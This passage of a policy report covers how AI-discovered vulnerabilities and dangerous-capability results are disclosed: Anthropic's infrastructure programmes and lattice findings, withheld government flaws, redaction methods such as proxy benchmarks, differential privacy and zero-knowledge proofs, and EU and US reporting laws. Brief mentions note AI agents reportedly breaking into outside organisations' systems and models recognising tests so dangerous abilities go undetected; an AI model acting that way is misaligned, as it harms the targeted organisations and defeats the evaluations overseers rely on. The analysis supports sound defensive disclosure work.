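When AI became good at finding flaws, the companies that protect operational technology (OT) were not the first to be warned. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software, and it began mainly with large technology and finance companies. Anthropic's choice of early users in effect determined whose flaws would be found first. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported in May that OT suppliers were pressing for access.

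In October Anthropic started the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which gives OT defenders its best models, on-site engineers and threat research. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) lists the 11 founding partners, including Dragos, Booz Allen and the controller manufacturer Rockwell Automation. All are equipment makers, consultancies or security companies, and none is mainly a utility. Anthropic chose them because operators already rely on them. This is reasonable, since a small waterworks has nobody to receive a technical report, but it means that utilities will hear about many flaws from companies that sell the remedy.

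Anthropic (2026) says of Project Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", because finding flaws has become easier than dealing with them. The new programme could help most with the latter, for instance by working out which barriers protect a device that nobody can patch. However, Constantin says it is unclear how the partners will test fixes without interrupting service, or who will pay for the computing.

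### The lattice results

A finding can also affect infrastructure without being a flaw in any product. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published mathematical results about lattice cryptography that an unreleased Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography is the basis of new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers, and utilities will build these standards into equipment that stays in place for decades. Anthropic had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier, on 16 November, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026).

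The two-week delay gave experts time to find out whether the result was dangerous. Anthropic did not need a longer delay, although two weeks is far too short to replace an encryption standard. Some of the experts belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers that advises on how to disclose a break in encryption. The panel's verdict came out on the same day as the papers.

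The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack matters in theory. For schemes with a fixed number of components, its running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each component, so larger components add much less security than experts had believed. But the current standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. Against the weakest version in use, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than attacks already known. The panel expects the attack to improve, and advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support and design systems so that they can replace one method quickly, which OT operators will find the hardest of the three.

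Full publication was easy to defend because attackers gained nothing they could use and defenders learned which designs to prefer. The panel also asked AI companies to share their failed attacks, because a method that has resisted a serious attack deserves more trust. Companies seldom publish these failures, though doing so carries little risk.

The review had weaknesses as a model for other cases. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found that the panel had not said how it chooses incidents or whether it has any formal authority. An Anthropic employee announced the panel, though he said it was independent of the company. The embargo also did not prevent alarm, as rumours of a break in encryption were circulating in newspapers and on social media two days before the papers came out.

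### When governments keep the details

Some of those rumours may have concerned something else. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of a discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

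If he is right, withholding the details makes sense because the flaw is in systems that will take years to replace. But a warning without details is hard for an operator to act on. A utility that can replace the encryption on only a tenth of its equipment each year would want to know which tenth to replace first. The agencies could tell such operators privately, though the details might leak. In time, a researcher might be able to prove that a break exists without revealing how it works. The NSA also breaks other countries' encryption, so outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping a flaw secret to protect them or to exploit it.

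The United States has a formal procedure for that conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials from several agencies decide whether to report a newly discovered flaw to its vendor or keep it for spying and attacks. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the process must change because of the very large number of flaws they expect AI to discover. Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

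The case for keeping a flaw secret is weaker the sooner somebody else is likely to find it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of secret flaws and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of them within a year. At that rate, a flaw has a 25% chance of becoming known within five years, and a government might accept that risk. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, the chance would be 97%. AI also makes secret flaws easier to replace, so a government would lose less by reporting each one. Both effects favour disclosure, though an agency could still want to keep a flaw secret for a few weeks for one operation.

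Chinese law determines who is told first. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its product has had to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, usually long before a fix exists. The law also bars researchers from publishing before the vendor has a fix, unless the vendor and the ministry agree, and from releasing tools that exploit the flaw. The ministry shares reports with other state bodies. In 2022 Microsoft said the reporting rule had probably contributed to a rise in attacks by Chinese state groups using previously unknown flaws. That is plausible but hard to prove, since the groups may have become better at finding such flaws themselves.

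The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is also due to require early reports, starting in September 2026. Manufacturers will have to warn a national coordinator and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, but only about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. European officials will therefore learn mostly about flaws that at least one attacker knows, while Chinese officials also learn about flaws that no attacker has found.

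In late 2021 a researcher at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program built into much of the world's software, and reported it to the foundation that maintains it, as coordinated disclosure requires. China's industry ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. The Chinese rule on reporting flaws also forbids giving details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who found a flaw in a German controller could tell the manufacturer but not the utilities abroad that use the controller.

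## Abstraction: showing a weakness without showing how to use it

Once the people who can fix a weakness have been warned, the research team still has to write a public account, which attackers can also read. Abstraction means reporting a finding in enough detail to support the conclusion but not enough to let a reader repeat the attack. Readers should still be able to judge whether the claim is true and protect their own systems.

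Researchers can also cut too much detail. "We found a serious weakness in power grids" helps no attacker, but it gives operators nothing to check and sceptics nothing to test. NNSA did better when it gave Anthropic's staff risk indicators that describe worrying conversations without explaining what makes a weapon work. Other methods range from leaving out names to cryptographic proofs about files that nobody else has seen.

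### Aggregate scores and unnamed systems

The simplest method is to publish totals instead of individual results. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on the risks of Meta's programming model CWM, gives each model's percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology and chemistry. In chemistry, CWM scored 64.6% and the older Llama 4 Maverick 76.5%, with margins of error of a little over four points. The scores support the report's conclusion that CWM has no more of this knowledge than comparable models anyone can already download, and an attacker can learn from them at most which model is better at chemistry.

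A total score of 65% could reflect partial knowledge of every subject, or complete knowledge of one dangerous subject and little of the rest. Separate scores for each subject would distinguish these cases, but they would also show attackers where a model is most useful. Small differences between scores also say little about which model is weaker. CWM had the lowest chemistry score of the four models tested, but Qwen3-Coder's 65.9% was too close to CWM's to show a real difference.

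Authors can also leave systems unnamed, as GAO did by calling its chatbots Platforms A to D. This offers less protection when the paper gives other results for the same system. If a paper reports that an unnamed open-weight model scored 73.3% on a public benchmark, anyone can run that benchmark on a dozen candidates and look for a match. Rounding the score to "about 70%" would make this harder without removing anything most readers need.

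### Harmless proxy tasks

Uplift studies often replace real attacks with harmless proxy tasks, many of which researchers can publish in full. The best-known example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a first version with 4,157 questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The version in the conference paper, also from 2024, has 3,668 questions.

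The benchmark's questions cover knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. In computer security, for instance, they cover reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program works, but not how to attack a power grid. A model that knows nothing about reverse engineering is unlikely to be much help with such an attack.

Li and colleagues asked experts to flag any sensitive questions and immediately removed the ones they flagged. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then helped assess the whole set against US export controls (the ITAR and the EAR).

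The screening removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept private and used to check the public set. The team tested two models on both sets, before and after using a technique called unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge. On the public biology questions, unlearning cut one model's score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on the private questions were similar, both before and after unlearning. Other researchers can therefore use the public questions with some confidence that they track the more dangerous knowledge. But the check covered only biology and two models, and outsiders can't repeat it.

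#### How proxies mislead

A proxy can measure the wrong thing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained on filtered data, reports that three models all correctly answered 405 of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP when shown only the four answer choices. If each model had guessed independently, all three would have been right on about 20. The wording of the choices must have given away many of the answers, so part of a high score may reflect skill at taking tests. The study's stricter version of the benchmark leaves out those 405 questions.

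Even a sound proxy supports some conclusions better than others. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that its chemistry scores are also limited, because choosing one of four answers does not show whether a model would give dangerous help in a conversation.

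The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, warns that cheap early tests can suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may also go undetected. That risk applies to a harmless puzzle with four answer choices, which is easy to recognise as a test.

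### Synthetic power grids

Grid researchers can avoid protected data by working on a synthetic grid. Engineers at Texas A&M University have published several of these artificial networks, including one with 2,000 nodes set in Texas. They built it from public data and the general statistics of real networks, so it doesn't show the state's actual lines.

The installations in the Texas network are fictional, so the researcher whose AI agent ranked a region's equipment from public maps could run the agent on that network and publish everything, including which installations it chose. Other teams could repeat the test exactly. The researcher could then run the agent privately on the real grid and report only whether it performed about as well.

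The private comparison matters because a synthetic grid has only the features of a real grid that its designers thought to copy. If the agent's success depends on an oddity of real networks, such as an old line that no planner would build today, the synthetic grid may not include it.

Copying a real grid more closely reduces this problem but brings back the risk of disclosure. In *Differentially Private Obfuscation of Power Grid Dynamics*, Wu and Dvorkin (2026) add noise to a source grid's characteristics, then adjust the result until it responds to disturbances much as the source does. On a standard 30-node test network, stricter privacy made the copy less faithful, though the adjustment recovered much of the fidelity lost to the noise.

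### Differential privacy for grid data

The noise that Wu and Dvorkin add follows a method called differential privacy, which limits by calculation how much a published number can reveal. Fioretto, Mak and Van Hentenryck (2019), in *Differential Privacy for Power Grid Obfuscation*, used it to hide the electrical properties of transmission lines and transformers. The basic rule is:

published value = true value + random noise of scale Δ/ε

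The sensitivity, Δ, is the most the published answer can change when the true value for one line changes by a chosen amount, α. If the operator publishes the value itself, Δ equals α. The privacy budget, ε, sets how strong the protection is, and a smaller budget means more noise. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero, and its average size equals the scale.

This guarantees that if two possible grids differ in one line by no more than α, any published result is at most e^ε times as likely to come from one as from the other.

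Suppose a line's conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it, is 5.00 units. The operator chooses α = 0.1 and ε = 1, so the noise has a scale of 0.1. If the random draw is +0.07, the operator publishes 5.07. After seeing this value, an attacker who had thought 5.00 and 5.10 equally likely can't be more than 73% sure of either.

| Privacy budget ε | Noise scale | Range that holds 95% of published values | Attacker's greatest possible certainty |
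|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 4.97 to 5.03 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.70 to 5.30 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.00 to 8.00 | 52% |

The last row protects the line well but makes the published number nearly useless. Fioretto and colleagues divide the budget among three estimates, the line values and two sets of averages, which triples the noise scale to 3α/ε. For this line the scale would be 0.3, and 95% of published values would fall between about 4.1 and 5.9.

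The guarantee also covers only small differences, such as whether the true value is 5.00 or 5.10, and does not hide whether it is 5 or 50. The method does not change the network's layout, loads or limits, so an operator who needs to hide which substations connect to which would need a different method.

#### Restoring a grid that works

Changing every line in a network at random may produce a grid that could not carry electricity to its customers. Fioretto and colleagues added plain noise to four standard test networks, 100 times each, with ε = 1. Between 0% and 80% of the noisy versions still worked when α was 0.01, depending on the network, and none worked when α was 0.1 or more.

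Their method therefore adds a second step, in which a program searches for the line values closest to the noisy ones that meet three conditions: electricity can reach every customer within the network's safety limits, the cheapest way of running the grid costs nearly the same as in the original, and each line stays near the noisy average for its voltage. With this step, all but one of the versions worked. The step doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the program uses only the noisy values and information that the method treats as public, such as the cost of running the grid.

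#### How much the attacker loses

The team then simulated three attackers, each able to disable the same share of lines on the true network. One chose lines at random, one used the published noisy version, and one used the real data. The team measured the damage by how much of the demand the grid could still serve.

When the attacker had the real data and could disable enough lines, the grid could serve almost no demand after the attack. The attacker with the noisy data did much less damage, and as α increased, the damage approached that of the random attacker. At that point, the published data gave almost no help in choosing lines. But the simulated attackers followed one simple rule, and Fioretto and colleagues left more sophisticated attackers for later work.

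The protection weakened when the team made the noisy version more realistic. Because demand on a grid varies, they required it to behave like the original under several levels of demand instead of one. When it had to match seven or more levels, an attacker using the noisy version picked, on average, up to 90% of the lines that an attacker using the real data picked. The mathematical guarantee did not change, because it covers only the values of individual lines, so an operator who relied on it without running the attack test would have missed the problem.

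### Hash commitments

A team that wants to withhold its findings for now can still prove later what it knew. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint, which the team can publish in place of the file. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody can reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its fingerprint or find a second file with the same one. When the team releases the file years later, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the file existed when the fingerprint was published and has not changed since.

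Publishing a report's fingerprint could settle disputes about who warned whom. If a manufacturer claims that a flaw appeared only after an update, the researcher can release a report that matches a fingerprint published before the update. But a fingerprint doesn't show that the report is correct or that it was the only one. A dishonest team could publish fingerprints of ten contradictory reports and later reveal whichever turned out to be right.

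Short or predictable text is a greater danger for infrastructure research. Suppose a team publishes a fingerprint of the name of one vulnerable site out of 1,000. Anyone can compute the fingerprints of all 1,000 names in less than a second and find the match. The team can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint and keeping that number secret until the release.

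A team that publishes the fingerprint of a secret design should state exactly which file it used, because a fingerprint that changes without explanation looks like tampering. Google published the SHA-256 fingerprints of two secret designs in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), and the fingerprints changed between the paper's first and second versions. The team explains that the designs were the same but that it had switched to computing the fingerprints from the original files. Readers can still check the old fingerprints against the first version's code.

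### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden file does what its owner claims, which a commitment can't. It lets someone prove a statement about a secret without revealing anything else about the secret. For example, a person could prove that they know two numbers that add up to five without revealing whether the numbers are two and three or one and four.

Google's paper concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web connections and helps equipment check that software updates are genuine. A large enough quantum computer could break it, though none exists yet. Google's researchers found a way to perform the most demanding step of the attack with far fewer computing resources. They wanted to publish the new resource estimate, because people who overestimate what an attack requires may put off replacing their encryption. They withheld the circuit, the detailed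 design of the step, because attackers might use it and the affected systems are hard to fix. But an estimate without supporting evidence would have looked unscientific.

The team wrote a program that takes the secret circuit as input and computes its fingerprint. The program generates 9,024 random test cases from the circuit's own data, so the team can't choose easy ones. It runs the circuit on every case, checks the answers and counts the resources used. Other software then produces a short proof that this program ran to the end on a circuit with that fingerprint. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

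A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most 0.99^9,024, or about 1 in 2^130. The attack tolerates errors of 1%, so this is good enough. The proof also limits the size of the circuit. One of Google's two versions uses at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that account for most of the cost. By the paper's formula, the full attack repeats the step 28 times and adds a table lookup each time:

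(2,700,000 + 3 × 2^16) × 28 ≈ 81 million

This is within the 90 million gates Google announced, so a reader can check the main estimate with a calculator. The proof does not cover Google's other estimates that the attack would need fewer than half a million physical qubits (the hardware units of a quantum computer) and could take as little as nine minutes. Those estimates depend on assumptions about future machines.

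#### A forged proof

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that beat Google's on every measure. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company did this by exploiting bugs in Google's program to make it miscount, not by making a scientific discovery. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stood. Trail of Bits concludes that such a proof doesn't remove the need for trust. Readers have to trust the software instead of the scientists' word. Outsiders were able to find the bugs because Google had published its checking program.

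#### A secret that lasted two months

The circuit did not stay secret for long. At the start of June, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published an open design that needs similar resources in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). Gidney, who had discovered the more efficient method at Google, says in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the team had already published the method's main idea in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. He writes that anyone who read the earlier papers could "put two and two together", as Schrottenloher did.

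Gidney no longer favours publishing such proofs, for three further reasons. Announcing that a secret exists attracts people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and criminals and governments learn from a proof whom to threaten for the answer. He now thinks his field should publish openly.

His conclusion applies only partly to infrastructure. A clever reader can rediscover a mathematical idea, but nobody can deduce a particular plant's settings from earlier papers, so site details should stay secret for much longer. The method's main limit for infrastructure is that it works only for claims a program can check. Researchers have shown that it works for some known software flaws. But no program can check that an attack plan would succeed at a real waterworks, or that an AI model's advice is dangerous, unless someone first reduces the judgment to a rule.

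### How safe summaries combine

Google's secret leaked through the combination of two publications that each seemed safe. The proof showed that an efficient circuit existed, and the earlier paper explained a technique without connecting it to this attack.

In a hypothetical case, a team tests an AI agent at one of 1,000 similar plants and keeps the plant's name secret. Its paper mentions the type of equipment, a conference talk mentions the region, and a press release mentions a recent change of owner. If each fact is true of one plant in ten, and the facts are independent, any one of them leaves an attacker with 100 candidates, but all three together leave one.

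Averages can also reveal the result for a single plant. Suppose a paper reports an average success rate of 60% across five plants, and a later talk reports an average of 50% for the four that belong to one company. The rate at the fifth plant must then be 5 × 60 − 4 × 50 = 100%, which neither author intended to publish.

In differential privacy, the privacy budgets (ε) of repeated releases add up. If an operator publishes the same line's conductance five times, with fresh noise and ε = 1 each time, the total budget is 5, and the attacker's greatest possible certainty rises from 73% to more than 99%. No similar formula exists for prose, but a team can apply the principle by keeping a list of everything it has released about a finding, including talks, code and advisories, and checking each new item against the whole list.

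AI has reduced the effort needed to combine published information. Trail of Bits' author, who had no experience of programming quantum computers, worked out from published papers which problem Google's circuit must have solved. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger effort that followed, a public contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents competed to improve circuits for the same step. Circuits were scored by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of gates. By 26 July the contestants had reduced the score from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, about half of Google's 2.993 billion. The comparison is rough because the two circuits do slightly different jobs. The contestants also had published designs to build on, and one of the organisers was a co-author of Google's paper. Still, they publicly beat Google's withheld result only four months after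 Google announced it.

Long and colleagues think the approach works when a computer can score each attempt, because agents can then try thousands of variations without a human judge. An infrastructure research team that withholds an attack but releases the simulated plant it used, complete with automatic grading, may therefore still make the attack easy to rebuild.

### Trying to rebuild what was left out

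Authors are poor judges of whether a draft reveals what they withheld, because they already know it. A better check is to have a separate team try to reconstruct the withheld part from the draft. Britain's data protection regulator recommends a similar test for anonymised personal data, in which a "motivated intruder" with ordinary skills and public sources tries to identify the people the data describes.

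The authors first write down what they are withholding and what would count as recovering it, so that they can't change the criteria afterwards. The rebuild team then tries to recover the withheld details within a fixed amount of time, using the draft, everything the authors have already published and the best AI tools available. A comparison team gets all of this except the draft. If both teams recover the same details, the draft isn't what reveals them, though the authors might still want to warn someone. If only the rebuild team recovers them, the authors need to cut material from the draft.

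A successful rebuild creates the material that the authors wanted to keep from spreading, so the teams should work on isolated computers, use AI models that don't send text to an outside company, and follow the same legal rules as the original study. After revising the draft, the authors need a new team because the first one already knows the answer.

A failed attempt to reconstruct an attack from a paper is only modest evidence that the paper is safe to publish. If ten independent teams all fail, the true chance that a similar team would succeed could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. AI agents could make hundreds of attempts at little cost, but copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so their attempts wouldn't be independent. Next year's models may also succeed where this year's failed. For equipment that will stay in use for decades, researchers should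 leave out more detail than the test seems to require.

Google could have predicted the result of such a check without running one. Gidney writes that the team did not expect the secret to last the year.

### One finding at three levels of detail

In this invented example, a team tests whether an AI agent can get from a waterworks' office network into the network that controls the pumps.

| Version | Text |
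|---|---|
| Public summary | In a laboratory test, an AI agent got from a simulated waterworks' office network into its control network. It failed when staff had separate accounts on the two networks. Operators should check whether theirs are separate. |
| Research paper | The agent succeeded in 6 of 20 runs with shared accounts and in none of 20 runs with separate ones. It began with access to the office network, and no security staff were watching. The settings came from no real site. |
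| Technical appendix | A run succeeded if the agent changed a harmless marker on the control network within eight hours. Two engineers graded the records without knowing which set-up each came from. The team withheld the prompts, the records and the agent's software, but published a fingerprint of each. The AI developer and the equipment makers have copies. |

An operator can act on the summary alone, but a sceptic needs the paper, which shows that a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time and that the conditions favoured the agent. Another research team could use the appendix to design a comparable test on its own equipment. It could also request the withheld material through gated access, where material is released only to vetted people under agreed conditions.

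None of the three versions names a product or describes a step the agent took. The third adds more about how the team measured success than about how the agent achieved it, and details about measurement are usually the safest technical details to publish. But attackers can read all three versions, so the rebuild team should work from all of them at once.

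## Laws and standards that require safety results to be published, and what may be redacted

Secrecy laws, export controls and a research team's own caution all limit what a published study contains, but some newer laws require disclosure. The EU and California already require companies that build the most capable AI models to report how dangerous those models are, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. These laws apply to developers, so a university team that tests somebody else's chatbot doesn't have to report under them. They deal with hazardous detail mostly by letting the company remove it.

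### The European Union: a full report and a public summary

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

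A company that signs must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version. The report contains all test results relevant to the model's risks. It also explains how the company ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's abilities and, where possible, how well people did on the same tasks. The company must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It may redact only what national security laws require.

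Random samples prevent a company from showing only its most reassuring transcripts, but five samples can easily miss a problem. If a model gave dangerous help in 10% of its answers, five random answers would have a 59% chance of including none of them. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 29 samples. The AI Office can ask for more than five, and will probably have to in order to detect rare but serious failures.

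The exception for national security laws affects American companies most. None of them could send the AI Office a sample containing Restricted Data. Anthropic also could not send NNSA's detailed nuclear results, because it does not have them. A sample from a chemical-weapons test might need an export licence, like the report that the Californian team emailed to London. The code does not define "national security laws". Export controls probably qualify, but a company would want that confirmed before sending the AI Office a redacted report.

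The public gets much less information. A company must publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safety or security measures if published. The code does not require the company to mark these removals.

Reports of serious incidents also go to officials rather than the public. If a model contributes, even indirectly, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company must tell the AI Office within two days of learning of the model's involvement. This is the shortest deadline; for a death, it is 10 days. Operators of similar plants will hear about the disruption only if officials pass on the warning.

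### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases such a model. The summary can appear in a system card. The developer can redact the published version to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

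Unlike the European code, SB 53 requires a developer who redacts text to describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for redacting allows, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. A note such as "we removed three model answers because they contained correct technical steps" would satisfy the first requirement without helping an attacker.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law in many respects. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state opened its registration portal in November. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and that the public will have no right to see those reports. Fines for repeat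 violations are higher than California's, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes; enforcement since August 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Public gets | A summary, where necessary | Safety framework and transparency report | Safety framework and transparency report |
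| Officials get privately | The full Model Report and incident reports | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports |
| Grounds for removal | Safety and security measures; commercial sensitivity | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Broadly as in California |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
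| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

California also exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, the state will produce an annual report with anonymised totals. These will give some information about trends but may still identify a company, for example if only one incident happens in a year and newspapers have covered it.

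#### A gap for infrastructure

The two state laws cover less infrastructure research than their subject suggests. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

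This definition covers a model that attacks a power grid on its own, but apparently not one that guides a human attacker through the same attack step by step, because the human is overseeing the model and a cyberattack is not one of the listed weapons. A developer could therefore find that its model greatly helps people attack the grid and leave that out of its report without breaking either law. The European code does not have this gap, because it lists offensive cyber capabilities and risks to critical infrastructure among the things companies must consider.

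SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion is better read as not covering a plan that a model assembles from scattered public facts, as in GAO's tests, because nobody has published the plan in that form.

Both laws also determine which models they cover partly by the computing power used in training, so they will miss a dangerous model if its developer found a way to train it with less. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

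### Could federal law override the states?

So far, the federal government has not overridden state AI laws such as New York's RAISE Act. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". But an executive order can't repeal a state law; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

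In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from regulating the same risks. Illinois's law starts in 2027. Two House members released their own draft bill the same week. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) warns that Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, but the federal tests meant to replace them would take years to develop, leaving no working rules in the meantime. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that two senators proposed a federal AI Safety Board in September, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The ATOMIC Act would add federal nuclear testing.

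Congress does not appear to have passed any of these by early December. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. New York is preparing as if its law will stand. On 17 November, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

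### Who checks the redactions?

A company that removes a result on security grounds usually decides for itself whether those grounds are genuine. Khan criticises OpenAI's proposal because the developer would write the safety framework and the report, and would also choose the redactions, under categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The proposal's annual audit would not solve this problem, because the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, not whether the report was complete. Khan wants companies to file a confidential unredacted copy with a regulator, and wants someone to rule on disputed redactions.

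In Europe, the AI Office holds the full report, so its staff could compare it with the public summary. However, the code sets out no procedure for restoring a passage that the company should not have cut. In California, the company keeps the unredacted text, and officials would normally see it only in an investigation, but readers at least learn that something is missing and roughly why. Most large developers release one system card worldwide, so the AI Office could check a company's explanations for its redactions under Californian law against the full report.

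All these laws let companies protect trade secrets or other commercial information, so a company has little need to pass off a trade secret as a security risk. None of them lets a company redact information because it is embarrassing. The US rules on unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI) expressly forbid officials to use that label to hide a mistake, but neither SB 53 nor the European code has an equivalent rule for redactions. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and this should cover a dishonest explanation for a redaction.

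A checker could start by asking what an attacker would gain from the redacted passage. Suppose a company reports that its safeguards stopped "most" dangerous requests and redacts the exact figure, which was 60%. Publishing the figure would add little for an attacker, who can find out by trying the chatbot, but a regulator or customer would learn a great deal from it. The company would need a better reason than security to redact it, but would hardly need to explain redacting a prompt that still gets past the safeguards.

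Checking redactions need not take long. If a company made 50 redactions and five were unjustified, an official who checked 10 at random would have a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. But the official would need enough expertise to recognise an unjustified redaction, and the offices are small. New York's AI office got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

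The AI Office has more power. Since 2 August it has been able to demand information, request access to a model, issue fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Later requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. The office had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). That is a good sign, because it means somebody read the documents and noticed what was missing. But those incidents had made headlines around the world, and the office may not examine a redacted test result as closely. One criticism, made in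 an open letter that Uuk summarises, is that the most demanding EU duties still rest on what companies declare about themselves.

Employees and outside evaluators may be the first to notice an improper redaction. The AI Office now has a secure tool for whistleblowers, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The code also lets outside evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings, so a company can't use its own summary to justify silencing them. But evaluators often can't confirm what a company reports. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators tend to get limited access, limited information and days rather than weeks to do their work. According to a California Assembly analysis, an early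 draft of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not.

### STREAM: what a useful report contains

A company can obey all these laws and still publish results that nobody can interpret. "The model scored 65% on a chemistry test" is a summary of a result, but a reader needs to know what the test measured and what score would have been worrying. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) drew up a voluntary reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, to fill this gap for chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers six subjects:

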